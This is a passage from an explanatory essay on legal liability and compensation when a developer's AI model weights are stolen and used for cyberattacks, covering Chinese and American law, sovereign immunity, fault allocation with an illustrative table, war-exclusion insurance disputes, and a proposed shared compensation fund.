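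Article 1242 of China's Civil Code addresses a similar problem. Someone who illegally possesses a highly dangerous object is liable for the harm it does, and the owner shares liability for the whole loss unless it can prove that it took great care to keep others from getting the object. Lawmakers had explosives, poisons and similar substances in mind, and a Chinese court might well refuse to apply the article to model weights. If a court did apply it, the burden of proof would fall on the developer, which knows how it guarded the weights. That would spare victims one of their worst problems in an American court.

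Suing a government is harder still. The United States allows some negligence suits against itself, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 2004 that it does not allow them for injuries suffered in a foreign country, even if the mistake happened on American soil. Robert Stevens's widow could sue because he died in Florida, but she could not have used the same law if the anthrax had killed him in Brazil. She could not easily have sued the United States in a Brazilian court either, because states generally have immunity in each other's courts for acts of government.

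Immunity also protects a state that uses a stolen model. A man in Maryland sued Ethiopia, saying it had infected his computer with spyware. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed the suit because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. A victim's government can take up such a claim through diplomacy, but it may prefer to trade the claim for something else, and it decides whether the victim receives any money it recovers.

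### Dividing a loss larger than the insurance

Suppose a gang steals a model from a careless developer and sells it to a second group, which uses it to attack companies in twenty countries. The victims overcome every obstacle and win in an American court. The jury assigns 35 percent of the fault to the thieves, 40 percent to the attackers and 25 percent to the developer. Nobody can find the thieves or the attackers. The developer has $1 billion of insurance and could raise another $29 billion by selling everything it owns. These figures are invented.

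How much the victims receive depends partly on whether the developer owes only its own share or must also cover the criminals' shares. American states differ. In California, a defendant can owe all of the victims' economic losses but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, recommends that a defendant who carelessly failed to protect someone from a deliberate wrong cover the wrongdoer's share too. The table compares the two rules for an attack as costly as NotPetya and for one twenty times as costly.

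| Total loss | What the developer must cover | Developer owes | Developer pays | Victims recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | Its own share | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 25% |
| $10 billion | The whole loss | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $200 billion | Its own share | $50 billion | $30 billion | 15% |
| $200 billion | The whole loss | $200 billion | $30 billion | 15% |

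The rule determines whether victims of the smaller attack recover a quarter of their losses or all of them. It makes no difference to victims of the larger attack, because the developer cannot pay even its own share. Even in the mildest case, the insurance covers less than half of what the developer owes.

The insurer might not pay if the attackers worked for a government. After NotPetya, Merck's insurers refused its claim of about $1.4 billion, arguing that a Russian attack fell under the policies' exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023 because the exclusion was meant for military action, and the parties later settled. By then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude serious state-backed attacks from their cyber policies more explicitly. A developer could therefore be uninsured against state-backed attackers, who are the hardest for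 it to stop.

A legislature could require developers of dangerous models to carry more insurance or pay into a common fund, as governments have done for nuclear power. American law requires each reactor operator to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the pool provide more than $10 billion. An AI fund could pay foreign victims without making them prove which company had lost the model. Its members would also have a financial reason to inspect one another's security, since each would help pay for harm caused by models stolen from the others.
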